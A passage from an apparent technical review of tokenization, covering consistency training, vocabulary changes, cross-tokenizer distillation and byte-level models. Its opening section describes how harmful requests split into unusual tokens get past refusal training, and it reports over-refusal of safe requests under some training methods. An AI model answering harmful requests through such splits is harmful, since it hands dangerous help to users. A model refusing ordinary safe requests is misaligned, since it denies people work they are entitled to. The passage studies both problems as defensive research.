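where *s_c* is the canonical prompt and *j* runs over the tokens of the reply. The loss is zero if both copies give the same next-token probabilities at every position. Nobody has to label answers as good or bad, because the model's own normal behaviour is the target. Another version compares hidden states at the end of the prompt.

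Only the prompt is re-split, and Wolf and colleagues prove that this leaves the lowest achievable loss unchanged, since every split contains the same text and so the same information about the right reply. Splitting the reply at random would raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model would also have to predict an arbitrary choice of split. If training chose among the nine splits of "lowest" at random, even a perfect model would have an extra loss of log 9, about 2.2, each time the word appeared.

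To minimize that loss, a model has to reproduce the random splits. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B with StochasTok applied to both prompts and replies, 5.9 percent of its output tokens were non-canonical at a moderate setting and up to 92 percent at a higher one. When they re-split only the prompts, the figure stayed below 0.1 percent.

In the main test, OLMo 2 7B was trained on 4,053 ordinary and 1,547 harmful prompts, with eight random splits of each prompt. It was then given 200 new harmful requests with unfavourable splits.

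| Training | Unsafe answers, % | Refusals of safe requests, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 6.5 |
| Copying the reference on canonical prompts only | 32.5 | 10.2 |
| SFT on re-split prompts | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| Consistency training | 2.0 | 6.8 |

SFT on re-split prompts, with ordinary answers and refusals as targets, was just as effective against unsafe answers. But it made the model refuse far more safe requests and caused a larger drop in accuracy on general benchmarks. Ordinary SFT on canonical prompts from a general set of instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40 to 50 percent. SFT may be what makes replies to odd splits fluent, but those replies can still be unsafe.

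Consistency training needed harmful prompts in its data. Training on ordinary prompts alone reduced unsafe answers only to 31.5 percent, although it brought the hidden states for re-split harmful prompts much closer to normal. A Llama model also became less robust when it was trained on fewer distinct prompts, even with additional splits to keep the number of examples the same. The version of the training that matches hidden states depended less on the number of prompts.

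Wolf and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the original model's hidden states to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones. It detected every harmful prompt in canonical tokens but only 32 percent of those with unfavourable splits. The original model could still refuse these prompts, since adding the missing signal of harmfulness to its hidden states restored most refusals. After consistency training, the same classifier detected 92 percent of them, so the signal now usually survived the change of split.

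The trained model also responded more safely to harmful requests containing random spelling mistakes, although no such mistakes had been added to its training prompts. This fits Zheng and colleagues' idea that models process odd splits as misspellings.

So far, these results cover three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the training lowered each model's benchmark accuracy. It also made the smallest model refuse more safe requests. The experiments tested refusals in English, so they don't show whether consistency training would close the gaps between splits that Ghosh and Jyothi found in other languages.

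Consistency training could make some tokenizer-caused errors worse because it treats the response to the canonical prompt as correct. Llama 3.1 8B does arithmetic worse with the canonical digit grouping than with digits grouped from the right. If it learned to respond to right-grouped digits as it does to the canonical grouping, it would give the worse answers for both.

It might help to reverse the roles, giving the reference model whichever split works better and training the copy to match it from the canonical prompt. Preference pairs could serve the same purpose, with the answer to the better split preferred and the answer to the canonical prompt rejected. This would add little for arithmetic, because a program can already supply the right total. It would be more useful for a task such as describing what a piece of code does, where prompts split into single characters also helped Llama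 and free-form answers are harder to check automatically.

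## Changing or removing the tokenizer

Preference pairs and consistency training leave the tokenizer unchanged. A developer can also change it by adding or deleting entries, switching to another vocabulary, or having the model read bytes. This can remove the cause of an error, but the network and what it learned in preference training are adapted to the old tokens.

### Adding and deleting tokens

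To extend a vocabulary, a developer adds merges to the tokenizer and a row for each new token to both embedding tables. If the toy vocabulary gained a token for "lowest", the tokenizer would stop splitting the word into "low" and "est". The new token's rows could simply start as the average of the rows for those two tokens. FOCUS, a 2023 method by Dobler and de Melo, instead combines the rows of similar tokens that the old and new vocabularies share. The developer then continues training on ordinary text so that the new rows and the layers adapt to each other.

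*Bolmo* used FOCUS to extend the vocabulary of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to 200,000 and then 400,000 entries, including tokens that span several words. The model became faster and largely kept its performance, but somewhere between those two sizes, the computation needed to score every entry began to outweigh the benefit. In gpt-oss, doubling the vocabulary to about 400,000 would add 579 million parameters to the output table, and the model would use all of them to choose each token.

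Extending the vocabulary could also disturb earlier safety training, which Qi and colleagues found mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. If the new vocabulary has a single token for "I cannot", refusal training has never adjusted that token's rows in the embedding tables, so the chance of a refusal depends partly on how the developer initialized them. The model could still write the two old tokens, but continued training would teach it that this sequence no longer occurs. This is a prediction based on how embedding tables work, not a measured result.

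Pruning deletes embedding rows and merges. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges behind Llama's glitch tokens, they broke more tokens than they fixed. *One Byte, One Token* cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, which were the 256 bytes, some special symbols and unused placeholders. The new vocabulary needed no initialization because the old one already had a row for every byte. Each embedding table shrank from about 1.27 billion parameters to 2 million, and the other weights stayed the same.

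Before retraining, the pruned model predicted English text poorly, needing 4.43 bits per byte, compared with 0.59 for the original model and 8 for uniform guessing. The developers retrained it on dictionary entries and dialogues written by the original model, then mixed in Wikipedia text. Its performance in English recovered within 100 steps, but Chinese took almost the whole run. When answering without written reasoning, the final model matched the original on mathematics to within the margin of error, but scored 4.7 points lower on a Chinese exam and 5.7 points lower on following instructions.

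The retraining text was only in Chinese and English, and the byte version became much worse in other languages. The original model correctly answered a question about a capital city in all 22 languages tested, while the byte version did so in 13. The byte version could still copy a sentence exactly in every language, so it could still read and write the characters but had lost much of its ability to use them. Refusals or other trained behaviour could be lost in the same way if the retraining text doesn't include examples of them, but the study did not test refusals.

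### Moving a model to another tokenizer

Switching to an entirely different tokenizer requires initializing many embedding rows at once. Newer methods, including one that Minixhofer and colleagues published in 2025, therefore add cross-tokenizer distillation, which trains a copy of the model with the new tokenizer to match the original's behaviour. This is difficult because the two models assign probabilities to different units of text.

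Bytes can serve as a common unit. The Chinese news report *Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了* (henry, 2026) describes a method from Meta and the University of Washington that adds an end marker to every token and converts the teacher's token probabilities into probabilities for single bytes. Suppose a teacher gives "low" a probability of 0.6, "lo" 0.1, "l" 0.1 and "est" 0.2. The first byte is "l" with probability 0.8. After "l", the next byte is "o" with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and otherwise the token ends. After "lo", the next byte is "w" with probability 0.6/0.7 = 0.857. Multiplying these three probabilities gives the teacher's original 0.6 for "low", so the conversion loses nothing.

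In byte-level distillation, the student has to match only about 256 probabilities at each position, compared with 128,256 for Llama 3's tokenizer. Extrapolating from experiments with Llama 3 8B as the teacher, the researchers predict that byte-level distillation will overtake token-level distillation as computation grows, and that its maximum average accuracy will be 4 points higher.

Developers can sometimes transfer the original model's post-training to the new model instead of repeating it. *Bolmo* used task arithmetic to add the weight changes from Olmo 3 7B's post-training to the corresponding layers of its byte-level version. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, the byte-level model's score rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for the post-trained Olmo 3.

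The transfer covered only the layers between the embedding tables, because the byte model has no equivalent of the tables. It should therefore work only if a post-trained model still performs well with its embeddings reset to their base values. The researchers found that this is usually true, especially for larger models. When a model does perform well after the reset, most of what post-training taught it must be in the layers. The checkpoint came from reinforcement learning on instruction following, so the result doesn't show that refusals would transfer equally well.

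*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires no retraining. It computes next-byte probabilities from an ordinary BPE model at inference time, which makes the predictions of models with different tokenizers comparable. Proxy tuning can then multiply one model's probability for each byte by the ratio of a tuned model's probability to that of its untuned version. This can transfer instruction-following to the first model, but the models still take subword tokens as input, so the spelling information they have learned doesn't change.

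### Passing preferences between vocabularies

*CTPD* (Cross-Tokenizer Preference Distillation) uses a larger teacher model to guide preference training in a smaller student model with a different tokenizer. It divides each response into the smallest spans of characters that begin and end at token boundaries in both tokenizers. If the teacher splits "strawberry" into str + aw + berry and the student splits it into straw + berry, the shared spans are "straw" and "berry". The teacher's log-probability for "straw" is the sum of those for "str" and "aw", and can be compared directly with the student's.

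Both models first go through SFT. The developer then trains two more copies of the teacher, one with ordinary DPO and one with the preference labels reversed. If the first copy gives a span a much higher probability than the second does, the span is probably typical of good answers. The ratio between the two determines a weight *w_i* for each span *p_i*, and the student trains with DPO on the score

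$$s(x,y) = \beta \sum_i w_i \log \frac{\pi_\theta(p_i \mid x, p_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(p_i \mid x, p_{<i})}.$$

With the published settings, weights range from about 0.6 to 4.5 in preferred responses and from 0.2 to 1.6 in rejected ones. The SFT version of the teacher also replaces the usual reference model. In DPO, the reference model affects only the size of each update. The teacher therefore influences how strongly the student learns from each pair and each span, but the pairs still determine which response each update favors.

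The experiments used about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with Qwen 2.5 models as teachers and Llama models as students. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. TIS-DPO is an earlier method that weights individual tokens.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 62.99 | 40.67 |
| DPO | 65.64 | 41.68 |
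| TIS-DPO | 66.16 | 42.60 |
| CTPD | 67.42 | 43.26 |
| Teacher | 75.74 | 71.95 |

The gains over DPO are modest, at 1.8 and 1.6 points. For the 8B model, using the student as its own reference lowered the average to 65.27, and random weights lowered it to 54.80, so the teacher's judgements mattered. But none of the benchmarks measures refusals, spelling or which answers people prefer.

The student also keeps its old tokenizer, so the shared spans in numbers are Llama's three-digit groups rather than Qwen's single digits. If a rejected answer contains the wrong total 9802544191, the teacher can score each digit, but the student receives only one weight for a whole group, such as "419". On school mathematics, the 8B student scored 57.5 percent with CTPD and 54.9 percent with DPO, but it still had to calculate with digits grouped from the left.

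### Models that form their own chunks

A byte-level model needs no learned vocabulary, but its sequences are about four times as long as tokenized ones in English. Most designs shorten them inside the network. A small encoder reads the bytes, the model groups them into chunks, a large Transformer processes one vector per chunk, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), from Meta, starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard for a separate small model to predict.

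The H-Net of Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) learns where to cut as part of its normal training. It compares the encoder's vector for each byte, *e_t*, with the one before it:

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(W_q e_t,\; W_k e_{t-1})\big),$$

where *W_q* and *W_k* are learned matrices. If the two projected vectors are similar, with a cosine of 0.8, the boundary score is 0.1 and the bytes stay together. If the cosine is −0.4, the score is 0.7, and with a threshold of 0.5 a new chunk begins. A yes-or-no cut has no useful gradient, so the network also uses the scores as continuous weights when it passes information from chunks back to bytes. Errors in predicting the next byte can then change where the model cuts.

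An H-Net can repeat this process on its own chunks. *From Tokens to Bytes I*, an October 2026 post by Cartesia, the company developing H-Nets, shows an H-Net that first puts each word of "The end of tokens" in its own chunk, then joins "The end of" into one. Cartesia claims that H-Nets with one level of chunking need up to three to five times less computation than comparable models with BPE. It also claims that a larger model with two levels matched or beat an open 3-billion-parameter Transformer while using a tenth of the computation and data. The first comparison is better evidence about tokenization because Cartesia built all the models under controlled conditions, while the two models in the second may differ in other aspects of their training data and methods.

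*Bolmo* instead learns to copy the old tokenizer's boundaries. A cut after "flower" makes sense in "flowerbed" but not in "flowers", so the right boundary depends on the letter after the "r". Bolmo therefore looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt, and places more than 99 percent of boundaries where the tokenizer would. Training first adjusts only the small new parts around the frozen Olmo 3 layers, then the whole model. The resulting chunks are nearly the same as the old tokens, but the model can also read the letters inside them.

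*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) similarly converts Llama, Qwen and OLMo models into H-Net-style ones. But built-in chunking may not be essential for good results. *Byte Language Models* (2026) found that a plain Transformer trained on bytes learns to group nearby bytes internally, and that the longer sequences give it useful extra computation.

### Which errors disappear

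Some tokenization errors can't occur in a model that reads single bytes. Each text has exactly one byte sequence, so a prompt can't be split in a non-canonical way. A rare username can't have its own poorly trained token, and digits aren't grouped, so there are no groups to misalign.

Spelling doesn't improve automatically, though. The table compares Bolmo with Olmo 3 and two byte-level models trained from scratch. EXECUTE extends CUTE's letter tasks to other languages, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

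| Test, % correct | Bolmo 7B | Aleph Alpha 7B | BLT 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 78.6 | 54.2 | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| EXECUTE | 71.6 | 41.6 | 46.3 | 55.1 |
| GSM8K | 68.0 | 60.7 | 24.2 | 73.1 |

The two models trained from scratch did worse than Olmo 3 on letter-level tasks, although Olmo 3 uses subword tokens. Among models with about a billion parameters, a 2025 H-Net with two levels scored 24.2 percent on CUTE, compared with 27.5 percent for OLMo 2. The Bolmo researchers suggest that the scale of Olmo 3's training makes up for its tokenizer. Bolmo's training text included exercises similar to CUTE's, which must account for some of its lead. But Bolmo also beat a version of Olmo 3 trained further on the same text, so access to bytes probably helped too.

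*One Byte, One Token* offers a closer comparison because its byte model started from the original model's layers, but the retraining included a dictionary of Chinese characters. The scores are for answers without written reasoning.

| Task, % correct | Original Qwen | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute a letter (English) | 37.2 | 71.2 |
| Insert a letter (English) | 21.2 | 44.2 |
| Swap two letters (English) | 11.0 | 22.5 |
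| Swap two characters (Chinese) | 48.5 | 91.5 |
| Find a Chinese homophone | 96.5 | 57.5 |
| Count the strokes in a Chinese character | 63.0 | 47.0 |

Reading bytes made editing much easier, but the model still usually failed to insert or swap English letters. It also lost facts about Chinese characters that the original had associated with their tokens, and reasoning didn't recover them. On CUTE overall, the byte version scored 84.0 percent without reasoning, while the original, with its tokenizer, rose from 75.2 to 89.4 percent when it could reason first. Teaching a model to write out its work can therefore improve spelling more than replacing the tokenizer, though it uses hundreds or thousands of tokens per question.

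In languages other than English, results depend heavily on how the model forms chunks. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026), from the German company Aleph Alpha, describes models that use whole words as chunks. On a German version of the MMLU knowledge test, they fit 6.0 bytes into each position of the large network, compared with 3.3 for Llama 3.1. In English the figures were 5.2 and 4.3, so the new models no longer fit fewer bytes per position in German than in English. The company's conversion of Llama 3.1 8B also scored 53.7 percent on a set of German science questions, compared with 47.4 percent for the original, but additional training on German text could explain the improvement.

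A pure byte model could make Malayalam sequences longer, relative to English, than a tokenizer does. Each Malayalam letter takes three bytes, so a sentence with as many letters as its English translation would need nearly three times as many steps, compared with twice as many tokens in CLEAR's example.

There is little evidence on whether changing or removing the tokenizer helps with noisy text. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* claims better robustness to spelling variations but says this needs wider testing. Among the fourteen matched models of Altıntaş and colleagues, the one that read bytes was not the most robust to typos and similar changes.

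Working with bytes also creates new errors. A character such as × takes several bytes, and the byte version of Qwen sometimes generated the correct first byte but a wrong later one, which turned × into a geometric symbol. The developers could block invalid byte sequences, but they could not block valid sequences that encode the wrong character.

### Preference training on byte-level models

Aleph Alpha's models come closest to a byte-level model with full preference and safety training. The company trained them with SFT on about 2 million examples, some concerning safety, and then with length-normalized DPO. A judge preferred the converted Llama's answers to those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 71 percent of English comparisons and 74 percent of German ones, so preference training evidently works on such a model.

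The company did not test letter tasks, rare names or refusals after DPO, so the results don't show whether the expected errors disappeared. Its only safety benchmark, Winogender, tests for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns. The converted model scored 62.1 percent on it before post-training and 56.7 percent afterwards. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 62.3 to 41.4 percent. Tülu, which has an ordinary tokenizer, scored only 24.7 percent on the same trivia test after DPO, so the use of bytes probably did not cause the drop.

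*One Byte, One Token* describes a narrower experiment that used DPO to stop the byte model from repeating itself. The rejected response was longer in 99 percent of the pairs, with a median of 4,918 bytes against 634 for the preferred one. The developers therefore had to average over length. DPO reduced the share of bad responses from 11.9 to 7.7 percent, but accuracy on 300 mathematics problems fell from 97.7 to 80.7 percent. When they first fine-tuned the model on its own good answers, accuracy after DPO was 92.7 percent.

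Further training lowered the share of bad responses to 0.2 percent, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning. Its median reasoning length was 28 characters. The developers had chosen the shortest correct answers as the preferred ones, so the preference pairs rewarded brevity as well as the absence of repetition. The same mistake could happen with any tokenizer, and removing the tokenizer doesn't make a preference signal more accurate.

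### Why subword tokenizers persist

The main argument for subword tokens is speed. *One Byte, One Token* measured the speed of the two versions of Qwen on the same graphics card, one request at a time.

| | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | 22.9 | 24.3 |
| English characters per second | 115.4 | 24.3 |
| Chinese characters per second | 33.1 | 7.7 |
| Seconds to read a prompt of 65,536 bytes | 4.5 | 29.6 |

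Each step takes about as long as before but produces only one byte. Adding a component that proposes several bytes at once for the model to check could recover much of the lost speed, but the developers estimate that the byte version would still be slower.

Chunking avoids most of these extra steps but makes it harder to serve many users at once. Words end at different times in different responses, so some requests need the large network while others are still in the middle of a word. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* reports that its models therefore process batches of requests more slowly than a subword model that needs the same amount of computation.

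Training is the other large obstacle. Ai2, the institute behind Bolmo, argues that byte-level models remained a research curiosity because developers had to train them from scratch and couldn't keep up with improvements in data and post-training for subword models. Converting an existing subword model takes less than 1 percent of the usual training, according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the method's publication in *Nature* in October.

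Byte-level models can also be faster than subword models if their chunks are long enough. *Bolmo* generates text faster than Olmo 3 once its chunks average about 6.6 bytes, compared with roughly 4.4 bytes per token in its training text. Performance declines gradually as chunks get longer, so developers have to decide how much accuracy to trade for speed.
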